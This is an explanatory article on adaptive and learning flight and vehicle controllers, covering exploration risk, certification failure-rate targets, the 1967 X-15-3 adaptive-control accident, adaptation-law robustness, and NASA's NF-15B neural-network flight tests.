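# Learning controllers in road, air and farm vehicles, and the safety rules that limit learning during operation

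## Learning controllers, exploration and vehicle safety targets

A vehicle controller turns measurements of a vehicle's motion into commands for its steering, brakes, engine or control surfaces. In most cars, aircraft and tractors, engineers settle that conversion before delivery, and it changes only when somebody installs an update. A learning controller derives part of the conversion by fitting its control law, or the vehicle model behind it, to measurements. It may do better than a fixed controller when the vehicle's handling changes, as when a tractor moves from dry stubble to wet clay or an aircraft's tail is damaged. But learning how a vehicle behaves in an unfamiliar condition requires operating it in that condition, and a trial that goes wrong can kill people on board or nearby.

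Control engineers usually approach the problem by starting from a model of the vehicle and proving properties of the controller under stated conditions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and reward, start from data and mostly do without such proofs. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues surveyed both approaches in *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) and reported that the literature on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens of publications to more than a thousand in a few years.

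### The control loop and what learning can change

Control works as a loop. A sensor measures the vehicle's state, such as its speed or its position in the lane. The controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a command. An actuator, such as an electric motor on the steering column, carries out the command, which changes the vehicle's motion. The sensor then measures the new state and the loop repeats, often tens of times a second or more.

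Suppose a camera shows a car 20 centimetres left of the lane centre, and the controller turns the steering wheel 0.1 degrees to the right for every centimetre of error. It commands a steering wheel angle of two degrees, which falls to 1.2 degrees a few cycles later when the error is 12 centimetres. The multiplier of 0.1 degrees per centimetre is called a gain. The car wanders if the gain is too small, and if it is too large, the car overshoots the centre, corrects too hard the other way, and can swing wider with each pass. The right gain depends on speed, load, tyres and road surface, so engineers would like the controller to find it from data.

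Brunke and colleagues put the same loop into one equation:

x(k+1) = f( x(k), u(k), w(k) )

Here x(k) is the vehicle's state at time step k, u(k) is the command, w(k) is random disturbances such as gusts, and f is the vehicle's dynamics, which determine the next state. The controller, or policy, is a function that picks u(k) from x(k). A cost function scores how well the vehicle does its task, and constraint functions define which states and commands are safe, such as those that keep the vehicle in its lane or the steering within its range of travel. Designers seldom know f completely, so the survey splits it into a known part, often taken from physics, and an unknown part that must be learned.

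Learning can change this loop to different degrees. The lightest form adjusts only the gains and keeps the designers' formula. A deeper form changes the vehicle model that many controllers use to plan. In model predictive control, for instance, the controller uses the model to work out the best series of commands over a short horizon, applies only the first, and solves the problem again at the next step. Data can correct the model where its physics is only approximate, but Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, warn that an unconstrained neural network may predict motion that breaks physical law. They describe ways to build conservation laws, or a vehicle's steering and acceleration limits, into the learned model. They also want each prediction to include an estimate of its uncertainty. A Gaussian process, a popular choice,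 gives a prediction and a range around it for an untried input, so the controller can avoid inputs where the range is wide. In the deepest form, learning produces the whole policy, typically a neural network that maps sensor readings directly to commands and contains no formula for an engineer to inspect.

Adaptive control, which adjusts a controller during use, is an old idea. The designer writes a model with a few unknown parameters, such as the mass of a payload, and a fixed mathematical rule updates the estimates while the vehicle runs. For suitable models, the designer can prove that the control loop stays stable throughout. Brunke and colleagues identify three limitations: the designer must know the form of the uncertainty in advance, the estimates tend to overfit to the latest observations, and they may not converge to the true values. In robust control, the designer instead bounds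 everything that might differ from the model and finds one fixed controller that works across the whole range. This avoids the risks of learning during use, but the controller must allow for the worst case even on a calm day with dry tarmac.

When a controller learns matters as much for safety as what the learning changes. In offline learning, engineers train the controller before release, on logs, test-track runs or simulations, and then freeze its parameters. Testers can examine the frozen version, and the vehicle runs on it until somebody approves a new one. In learning during operation, the parameters keep changing while the vehicle is in use. If a fleet collects data all day and engineers use it to retrain and retest the controller off the road, the learning is still offline, because no vehicle changes its own behaviour between approvals. The distinction does not depend on the size of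 the learned part, so adjusting a single gain in flight counts as learning during operation, while running a frozen network with a million weights does not.

### Exploration

A controller that repeats what already works collects little information about the alternatives. Exploration means choosing an action whose result is uncertain, partly for the information it yields. For example, a controller that has always braked early and gently before a bend has no data on late, hard braking, so it has to try it at least once to find out whether it works better.

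Reinforcement learning depends on such trials. In one simple form, the program usually issues the command that has scored best so far and occasionally a random one. Good outcomes make it more likely to repeat an action, and bad outcomes make it less likely. After a crash, the program records a large penalty and gets better at avoiding that state. In a simulator, it can then try again almost immediately. In an occupied vehicle, the crash may injure someone before the program learns from it. The unmodified method cannot learn to avoid a crash until it has incurred a penalty for that crash or in a situation similar enough to generalise from.

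Brunke and colleagues therefore ask for safety during learning as well as in the finished policy. They add that any guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure the designer builds into the problem, so more data alone will not produce one. Their survey sorts constraints into three levels of strength. At the weakest level, the algorithm only discourages violations, either by adding a penalty to the cost or by keeping the expected total of violations under a threshold. At the next level, a probabilistic constraint holds with a stated probability p. At the strongest level, a hard constraint holds at every step.

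The probabilistic grade is less strict than it sounds. The survey's definition applies to each time step, and a controller that runs 50 times a second takes 180,000 steps an hour. With p = 0.999, it could break the constraint 180 times an hour and still comply. A violation need not be an accident, since the designer may have set the limit well inside the edge of the lane. But the vehicle safety targets discussed below are rates per hour, and converting this controller's rate per step to a rate per hour means multiplying it by 180,000.

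Moving the trials into a simulator removes the danger, but the simulator is itself a model and may lack exactly the unknown behavior that the controller was meant to learn. Brunke and colleagues describe the transfer from simulation to real machines as a research area in itself. Designers can instead restrict trials on the real vehicle. They can confine exploration to a safe set, meaning the states or settings from which they can show that the safety limits hold under stated assumptions, or they can add a simple, verified backup controller that takes over near a limit.

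### Hazard analysis, assurance levels and approvals

How much a vehicle's learning must be restricted depends on what the controller controls. A cabin thermostat and an aircraft elevator controller might use the same learning algorithm, but nobody would demand the same evidence for both. Safety engineers use hazard analysis to distinguish such cases. For each vehicle function, they ask what would follow if it stopped, worked wrongly or acted when it should not, and grade the effect. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that wrong or unintended action is often more serious than loss of a function. A harmful exploratory command falls into the more serious category because the controller is still running and is making the vehicle do the wrong thing.

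The grade fixes an assurance level, which determines how rigorously developers must specify, build and check the component. Aircraft software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, with E for software that has no effect on safety. Rushby describes DO-178B, the industry guideline that set objectives for each level, such as reviews, tests and traceable requirements. DO-178C replaced it in 2012. The table shows how many objectives DO-178B set for each level, beside the probabilities that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows for each grade of failure in large aircraft. The probabilities come from the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

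| Grade of failure condition | Typical effect | Probability allowed per flight hour, on the order of | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 65 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 57 |
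| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ or less | D | 28 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E | None |

Carmakers use a different scale, the Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) of ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics. Its letters run in the opposite direction, with ASIL D the most demanding grade and ASIL A the least. Besides severity, an ASIL depends on how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter and whether the driver could still avoid the harm. A fault that could kill may therefore get a modest grade if the dangerous situation is rare.

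These documents carry different legal weight. A regulation is legally binding. For large aircraft in the United States, the relevant regulation is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation code, which the FAA's August 2024 final rule, *System Safety Assessments*, amended. That section requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one. A standard such as ISO 26262 is published by a standards body, and companies follow it by choice, by contract, or because a regulator accepts it as a way of showing compliance. Guidance like the circular explains one acceptable way of meeting the regulation, and the FAA writes in it that its contents do not have the force of law. An approval applies to one product, such as a particular aircraft type, which the authority examines and certifies. As Rushby notes, authorities certify aircraft software only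 as part of a complete aircraft or engine, so a developer cannot get a certificate for a learning algorithm alone and then install it anywhere.

### Where the numerical targets come from

In the circular, the FAA takes "extremely improbable" to mean an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, or one occurrence in a billion hours. It traces the figure to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes together. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, 10⁻⁹.

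Rushby also derives the 10⁻⁹ figure from the size of a fleet. One hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic conditions, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for every condition gives about one expected catastrophe over the life of the fleet. Rushby observes that modern aircraft types have fleets of thousands and fly far more, yet regulators have kept the figure.

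The target applies to one failure condition at a time, and the FAA states that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". A calculated 10⁻⁹ is also insufficient by itself, and it does not make a design acceptable if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The nearest road equivalent to the aircraft target covers only hardware. Part 5 of the road standard (ISO, 2018) deals with hardware, including random failures such as a resistor burning out. Texas Instruments (2020), a chipmaker, lists the limits in that part as at most 10 FIT for ASIL D and at most 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. One FIT is one failure in a billion hours (In Compliance Magazine), so the ASIL D limit is 10⁻⁸ per hour. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018) describes the figure as an average over the item's operational lifetime. On paper,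 the strictest road limit is ten times looser than the aircraft target. The comparison is rough, because the aircraft figure applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, whatever mix of failures causes it, while the road figure applies to random faults in electronics.

### Why software has no failure rate

A manufacturer can test thousands of resistors to measure how often they fail, but code does not wear out. A program that mishandles a certain input does so every time, and the fault was present at release. Engineers call this a systematic failure. Rajaram (2020), writing for Texas Instruments, explains that developers manage systematic failures through rigorous processes and leave them out of the hardware metrics. The FAA similarly lets applicants rely on development assurance, a planned effort to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, because a complex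 system has too many states to test exhaustively. This effort must grow with the severity of a possible failure.

The hazard analysis requires a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and developers respond with more reviews and more tests of correctness. Rushby sees a conundrum in how these extra checks could lower the failure rate. One answer, which Rushby credits to earlier work by other researchers, treats the extra evidence as raising the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software has to meet the requirements that should have been written, whereas correctness only covers the ones that were. According to Rushby, most software errors come from wrong requirements.

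Either way, the evidence covers one piece of software with one set of parameters. For any modification to a certified aircraft, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. If every parameter update counted as a modification, nobody would have time to assess the updates a controller made while learning in flight, so the applicant would have to show beforehand that every setting the controller could reach is acceptable.

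### What the targets mean for exploration and testing

A rough calculation, using illustrative inputs rather than data from a real vehicle, shows how far free exploration is from meeting the aircraft target. Suppose a controller issues 50 commands a second and picks one in 1,000 at random in order to explore. It then issues 180,000 commands an hour, of which 180 are random. If one random command in a million is catastrophic, the catastrophe rate is 180 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, per hour, which is 180,000 times the target. At that rate, Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft, flying a combined 300,000 hours a year, would have 54 catastrophes a year.

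The one-in-a-million figure is a guess. The true share could be much lower, because a single wrong command that lasts a fiftieth of a second hardly moves a heavy machine, but a trial often has to last longer than that for the controller to learn anything. Even if the true share were 1,000 times lower, the rate would still be 180 times the target. Exploring less often would not be enough either, since a single random command per hour, at the original odds, would still give a rate 1,000 times the target. Harmful commands therefore have to be kept out of the set the controller draws from.

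Suppose a developer claims to have done that, and offers a clean record as evidence. How long must the record be? If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the value of λ at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, n must be about 3 billion failure-free hours. The 100-aircraft fleet would need 10,000 years to fly that many hours.

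Road deaths are more frequent, but demonstrating safety through test driving would still take years. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers, who in 2013 were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a death, n death-free miles give a confidence of C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R). With C at 95% and R at 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is 275 million miles. The rule of three, 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, gives the same answer. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

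That figure is a minimum because it assumes the cars never kill anyone. If their death rate were close to that of human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculated, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20%, which would take some 8.8 billion miles and 400 years with the same fleet. Weaker evidence would take fewer miles. At 50% confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles without a death would be enough. More common events also take fewer miles to test. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million miles without one would show with 95% confidence that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide the evidence needed on deaths.

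All these figures assume that the vehicle doesn't change during the test, because the formula uses one value of R for every mile. If engineers change the controller's parameters after 200 million miles without a death, the new version has driven only the last 75 million. Those miles alone support an upper bound of 4 deaths per 100 million, nearly four times the human rate. The earlier miles keep some value if the change was small. For failures graded as major, the FAA accepts the service history of similar equipment if the applicant identifies the differences and explains why the history still applies. That explanation requires an engineering argument about the change, because the mileage doesn't show whether the earlier history applies to the new version.

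When a controller learns during operation, its parameters may change every second, so no version builds up an operating record. A developer can instead test the learning rule, which stays fixed and therefore accumulates operating hours. But the settings the rule produces depend on the data it receives, so those hours are evidence of safety only to the extent that future conditions resemble past ones. A hundred million miles of good adaptation on dry roads provide little evidence about the settings the rule would reach on ice. The safety case depends less on that resemblance if the developer limits how far the parameters can move and verifies the settings within those limits before release.

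## The X-15 accident of 1967 and self-adjusting flight control

On 15 November 1967, a controller that adjusted only a few gains in flight contributed to the death of a test pilot, Major Michael Adams. Adams was flying the X-15-3, one of three X-15 rocket planes that NASA and the US Air Force flew between 1959 and 1968. Only the X-15-3 had this controller, the adaptive MH-96 built by Honeywell. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

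A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. Its rocket then carried it almost out of the atmosphere, and it glided back to land about 12 minutes after release. Its tail surfaces worked by pushing against the air, so they had almost no effect at the top of the climb but quickly became effective again on the way down. A gain high enough for thin air would make the aircraft overcorrect in thick air. The pilot selected the gains by hand on the other two X-15s, while the MH-96 set its own.

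### How the MH-96 set its gains

The MH-96 controlled pitch (nose up or down), roll and yaw (nose left or right) in separate loops. In pitch and roll, a simple model converted the position of the pilot's stick into the rate at which an ideal aircraft would rotate. The controller subtracted the measured rate from this ideal rate, multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly.

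To choose the gain, the designers used the fact that such a loop begins to oscillate by itself once its gain passes a critical value. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) and Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the steps:

1. A filter picked out the part of the control signal at the frequency where the loop oscillates near its critical gain.
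2. A rectifier turned that oscillation into a steady voltage proportional to its size.
3. A circuit subtracted a fixed reference voltage.
4. If the result was positive, motors turned the gain down. If it was negative, they turned it up.

The gain therefore stayed near the highest value at which the loop was still stable, and the controller did not need speed or altitude measurements. The small oscillation served as a test signal, but using it meant flying close to instability.

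Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and brisk stick movements all contained some of the filtered frequency, so they lowered the gain even when the loop was nowhere near oscillating. This happened often but rarely mattered, because even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling in the atmosphere.

A large, slow signal had the opposite effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the electronics cannot pass more than 10 volts, and a slow 15-volt command arrives with a 1-volt oscillation on top. The sum swings between 14 and 16 volts, but the output stays at 10. The filter then detects no oscillation, so the motors raise the gain.

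Pilots rated the X-15-3 above its sister aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere, mainly because the high gain damped oscillations early in re-entry. But on two earlier flights, large commands had saturated the electronics, the gain had risen past its critical value, and the pilot had briefly lost control in roll.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Small rockets called reaction controls turned the aircraft where the air was too thin for the tail surfaces to work. The MH-96 switched them on when its average gain rose above 90% of the maximum and off when it fell below 60%, because a high gain normally meant thin air. NASA engineers had already found in simulation that a sharp stick movement could lower the gain enough to switch the rockets off, and had added a filter and changed the switching logic to prevent this.

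Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that the B-52 released Adams at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in a wing-tip pod began to arc, and the arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The electrical noise kept the gains low, so the reaction controls stayed off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere. No light or gauge showed Adams that they were off. Thompson and Welsh note that the controls also happened to come back on just before each scheduled manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded when Adams tested it.

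At 10:31:40 Adams began a planned rocking of the wings, banked further than intended, and the nose started to drift to the right. The aircraft peaked at 266,000 feet, according to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*. Adams then switched to a second stick that controlled the rockets directly, but apparently misread the attitude display and turned the nose further off course. By the time the aircraft had descended to 240,000 feet, it was flying sideways, and it went into a spin.

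Adams reported the spin at 10:34:01. The aircraft made three turns and came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, through some combination of control and its own aerodynamic stability. It was then in an upside-down dive at Mach 4.7. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the nose began to pitch up and down. Seventeen seconds after that, at about 60,000 feet, the aircraft began to break up.

### Why the gain stayed high

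During the spin, Adams's large commands and the fast rotation masked the signals that normally lowered the gain, and all the gains rose to their maximum. As the aircraft fell into thicker air, the tail surfaces became more powerful and the critical gain dropped. The actual pitch gain did not drop with it, so the loop became unstable.

The oscillation grew until the tail surfaces were moving at 26 degrees per second, as fast as their actuators could drive them. An actuator at its rate limit falls behind its command, so a correction meant to stop the nose from rising may arrive when the nose is already falling and push it further down. This delay sustained the oscillation. The surfaces swept back and forth through 20 degrees, which at that speed takes about 0.8 seconds each way.

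The gain changer should have lowered the gain in response to an oscillation that large. Thompson and Welsh attribute the failure to commands from the pilot or the system itself, which kept the gain changer from responding. In the two earlier incidents, NASA traced the same failure to signals large enough to saturate the electronics and keep the oscillation from reaching the filter. The gain changer relied only on that filtered signal and did not separately measure whether a surface had reached its rate limit. The X-15 also used the same two tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so once pitch commands were moving them at their maximum rate, Adams had no effective roll control either.

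### The controller's share of the blame

The controller contributed to the accident first by lowering its gains, which disabled the reaction controls before the spin, and later by raising its gain, which produced the final oscillation. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to the loads from that oscillation. Nobody knows whether Adams could have pulled out of the dive if the aircraft had not been oscillating.

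Other failures put the aircraft into the spin. Management had not required environmental tests of experiments that it did not consider critical to flight, which allowed the faulty probe on board. The attitude display had two modes, and the evidence suggests that Adams responded to the less common one as if it were the normal one. When the computer feeding the display malfunctioned, Adams had no reliable backup at high altitude. Adams also forgot to disengage the MH-96 after changing sticks. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. The accident board speculated that Adams was prone to disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that this affected the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They considered ground control a much more important factor, because it saw erratic data and heard Adams report warning lights, yet kept telling Adams that the flight looked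 good. They judged that the aircraft could very likely have been recovered if ground control had called off the mission.

Thompson and Welsh likewise do not blame the adaptive controller alone, since faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final oscillation. But they write that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because its purpose was to cope with such practical limits. Its components worked as intended, but in conditions the designers had not considered. NASA's reliability models, which predicted 200 hours between failures, covered only broken parts and not this kind of failure. The flight record could not have ruled it out either, since 64 earlier flights of 12 minutes add up to only about 13 hours.

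### The gradient adaptation law

Control theorists later developed adjustment rules whose behaviour they could analyse mathematically. The simplest starts from a measured response y that depends on known signals ω, such as rotation rates and control positions, through unknown constants θ*, so that y = θ*ᵀω. The controller holds an estimate θ and predicts θᵀω. Its prediction error is ε = θᵀω − y. To reduce ε²/2, the rule moves θ down the slope of that quantity:

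dθ/dt = −γ ε ω

The positive number γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the prediction is too high and a signal is positive, that signal's parameter falls. To check that the rule is safe, let V = ‖θ − θ*‖²/(2γ), which measures how far the parameters θ are from their true values θ*. Substituting the rule gives dV/dt = −ε², so the overall distance never grows. The proof holds only if the formula for y is exactly right and θ* does not change.

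Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, examined whether a controller of this family would have saved the X-15-3. Their 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, sets out a simulation and this adaptation law:

dθ/dt = −Γ ω eᵀPB sign(Λ) − θ(1 − ‖θ‖/θmax)² f(θ)

The first term, like the simple rule, multiplies a signal by an error. The error e is the difference between the aircraft's motion and that of a reference model, Γ sets the speeds of adaptation, and P and B weight the errors by how the controls affect them. The matrix Λ describes how much of each control's power remains, but the law uses only its sign. The second term is zero until the parameters reach a preset size θmax, and beyond that it pulls them back. The controller also subtracts from e the part caused by actuators reaching their limits of travel.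 Otherwise it would keep adjusting the parameters in response to an error that no adjustment could remove.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft's full motion and rebuilt the MH-96 from published descriptions, with an automatic controller in place of the pilot. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and spun. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin. The new controller added adaptation to gains computed in advance for ten points along the planned flight. With it, the simulated aircraft completed its flight despite the same fault.

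The 2008 paper concluded that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely with modern controllers, but one simulated fault cannot support that conclusion. The simulated fault was a weak tail surface, whereas NASA's accounts describe electrical noise that lowered the gains and disabled the reaction controls. The adaptation law allows for limits on how far a surface can move but not on how fast, and the limit on speed sustained the real oscillation. The simulation also used an automatic pilot, which cannot misread a display. It shows that one fault is enough to produce similar motion in the model and that the new controller can handle that fault. It does not establish what caused the accident or how the controller would handle other faults. The 2010 paper is more cautious about the cause, and it names its controller for the limit on travel that it accommodates, where the earlier paper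 had called its design "provably correct". *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) addresses both limits by passing commands through a filter that enforces them, but the filter adds lag that the controller must also handle.

### Persistent excitation

The proof for the gradient law shows that the parameters do not get worse, but they may stay wrong. Adaptation stops whenever the prediction error is zero, which can happen with wrong parameters if the inputs never vary.

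Suppose an aircraft's pitch rate is r = aδ + b, where δ is the angle of the tail surface, and a and b are unknown. The pilot holds δ at 2 degrees and the controller measures 5 degrees per second. Both a = 2, b = 1 and a = 1, b = 3 fit this measurement exactly. At δ = 6 degrees, however, the first pair predicts 13 degrees per second and the second predicts 9. The controller needs a measurement at a second value of δ to choose between them.

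Persistent excitation is the condition that rules out this ambiguity. It requires that for some window length T and some positive number α, at every time t,

∫ ω ωᵀ dτ ≥ α I, integrated from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. In words, the signals in every window must vary enough to test every combination of the parameters. If they do, and the model is right, the estimates converge exponentially to the true values.

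This is the control engineer's counterpart of exploration in reinforcement learning. Smooth, steady flight provides little excitation, so an engineer who wants accurate parameters may have to add small test movements to the controls, which somewhat reduce comfort, precision and safety margin. Unlike a reinforcement learning program that tries random commands, the engineer knows the form of the model, and can work out beforehand which movements will be informative and keep them small. Many adaptive controllers do without sufficient excitation, because they can follow their commands well even with wrong parameters. The errors may then become apparent only when flight conditions change.

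### The Rohrs counterexample and its repairs

Even small errors in the form of the model can invalidate the stability proof. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) studied a wide class of adaptive controllers in the presence of fast dynamics that the designer has left out and disturbances in the measured output, both of which real machines always have.

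In their best-known example, the designer's model is dy/dt = −y + 2u. With the feedback command u = −ky, it becomes dy/dt = −(1 + 2k)y, so the loop is stable for every positive gain k, and a higher gain makes it respond faster. The real system also has a short lag between command and effect, which dies out about 15 times faster than the main response, so a designer might well ignore it. But with the lag included, the loop becomes unstable once k exceeds 17.

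A simplified calculation shows how adaptation can raise the gain past that point. If the controller is trying to hold y at zero, the gradient law for its gain becomes dk/dt = γy², so k can never decrease. Without disturbances, y decays to zero and k levels off. If the sensor has a constant error of 0.5, y settles near 0.5/(1 + 2k), which is never zero, so k keeps rising. With γ = 1 and k starting at zero, k reaches 17 after about eight hours, so a seven-hour test would have shown a steady and accurate controller.

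Rohrs and colleagues (1983) traced the problem to parts of the adaptive loop with infinite gain, where a bounded input can produce an unbounded output. They showed that sine-wave commands at particular frequencies could also cause problems. A journal published the work in 1985 with a commentary by Karl Åström, a leading control theorist. The journal's editor noted that the work had provoked discussion for years.

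Persistent excitation helps if the inputs vary at frequencies where the model is accurate, because it draws the parameters towards useful values instead of letting them drift. Engineers also changed the adaptation law. A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected noise. Leakage constantly pulls the parameters towards a chosen value, which also moves correct parameters away from their true values. In the example above, changing the law to dk/dt = γy² − 0.001k makes the gain settle at about 3.6. Projection keeps the parameters within a boundary, which the designer must know the system well enough to place.

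The two proofs that support these changes each assume conditions that an aircraft tumbling out of a hypersonic spin does not meet. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved that projection gives robustness to unmodelled dynamics, but only for linear systems that do not change over time and whose full state the controller can measure. The stability proof that Dydek and colleagues rely on, from Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, requires commands that vary slowly enough.

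NASA returned to the X-15-3 accident while preparing an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System, a rocket for crewed missions. The design borrows ideas from the X-15, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*. This time the engineers kept a conventional controller with gains scheduled in advance and used the adaptive part only to modify that controller's response, as VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall describe. The design first flew in 2022 on Artemis I, which carried no crew.

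## NASA's flight tests of neural networks that adapted in the air

Years before the Space Launch System flew, NASA added an adaptive correction to a conventional controller on a piloted jet. Its Intelligent Flight Control System project used an NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter with small movable surfaces called canards ahead of the wing. NASA wanted a controller that could help a pilot fly home after damage the designers had not foreseen. Engineers simulated the damage in software, so the crew could restore normal handling by switching the experiment off.

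### The pre-trained network

Engineers trained the first-generation network before flight to reproduce the aircraft's aerodynamic tables, and it did not learn in the air. It used the speed, the airflow angles and the positions of the control surfaces to compute stability and control derivatives, such as how strongly the nose pitches for each degree of tail movement. A conventional controller used these derivatives to recalculate its gains. Williams reports in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that this system flew in 1999 and 2002. By Williams's account the network was fixed, although FlightGlobal, a trade publication, reported that the software could "relearn" to fly the aircraft six times a second.

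Engineers had mistakenly used training data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. Pitch handling suffered in the 1999 flights, and the engineers noticed the mistake only afterwards. When NASA restarted the project in 2001, it left the error in place to see whether new learning software could detect it. In 2003, an algorithm estimated the derivatives in flight and a second network learned how they differed from the stored values. The team recorded these corrections without sending them to the controller, so a bad estimate could not affect the aircraft.

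The estimates needed persistent excitation, so an automatic manoeuvre moved the control surfaces at different frequencies for 15 seconds. Two runs gave corrections of 0.0025 and 0.0024 to the derivative that relates pitching to angle of attack, a change of more than 50%. The corrections to another derivative were less repeatable, at 0.0017 and 0.0030. In simulation, the corrections improved the predicted pitch handling by one grade.

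### The second generation's control law

The second-generation controller began flying in 2006. Its network weights changed in flight and affected the controls. It was a direct adaptive controller, which means it reduced the difference between the desired and measured motion without first identifying what had failed. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe its three parts, which are easiest to follow for roll.

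As in the MH-96, a reference model converts the pilot's stick position, δ, into a desired roll rate, p_ref:

τ dp_ref/dt = −p_ref + Kδ

K sets how much roll rate the pilot gets for each inch of stick, and τ sets how quickly it builds up. The baseline controller takes the error e = p_ref − p, where p is the measured roll rate, and computes a correction from its present size, its accumulated total and its rate of change:

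U_dd = K_p e + K_i ∫e dt + K_d de/dt

The neural network supplies an adaptive correction, U_ad, and the controller asks for the angular acceleration

dp_ref/dt + U_dd − U_ad

A simplified model of the aircraft then converts the requested accelerations, ẋ_c, into surface positions, u = B⁻¹(ẋ_c − Ax), where x is the aircraft's current motion. The matrix A describes how that motion changes on its own, and B describes how the surfaces affect it. A jammed surface makes B wrong, and the network is meant to compensate for the resulting error.

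Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, give the equations for the adaptive part:

U_ad = WᵀB_a

dW/dt = −G(Z B_a + L|Z|W)

B_a holds the input signals, such as the commands for each axis and the tracking errors, and W holds one weight for each signal. Z is the learning signal, another weighted sum of the error, its integral and its rate of change. G sets the speed of learning. The product Z B_a works like the gradient law described earlier. The term with L is leakage, which pulls the weights towards zero only when there is an error. For a single weight, the leakage is larger than the product once |W| exceeds |B_a|/L, so a bounded input cannot drive the weight up indefinitely.

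The computer updated the weights 80 times a second. The network was a weighted sum of its inputs, with seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. The designers had removed the products of inputs that would have made it nonlinear, which made each weight's effect easier to analyse. They also added dead zones, set at 120% of the errors that a healthy aircraft produced in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres.

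### Bounded weights and parameter projection

The designers also put a fixed limit on the size of each weight. Parameter projection is the general form of such a limit, and it can preserve a stability proof. Suppose the parameters θ have reached the edge of the allowed region, n is the outward direction there (a vector of length 1), and the adaptation law asks for a change y. If nᵀy is positive, y points partly outwards, and projection removes that part:

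Proj(y) = y − n(nᵀy)

The proof for the gradient law relied on θ never moving farther from the true values θ*. If the region is convex and contains θ*, (θ − θ*)ᵀn is never negative. Removing the outward part changes (θ − θ*)ᵀy by −(nᵀy)(θ − θ*)ᵀn, which is zero or negative, so projection never increases the distance.

If the true values lie outside the region, the parameters cannot reach them. In the F-15's formation flights, the weight on the pitch command generally reached its limit of −0.5. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that a higher limit might have allowed better pitch tracking, but a higher limit also gives a faulty network more control over the aircraft.

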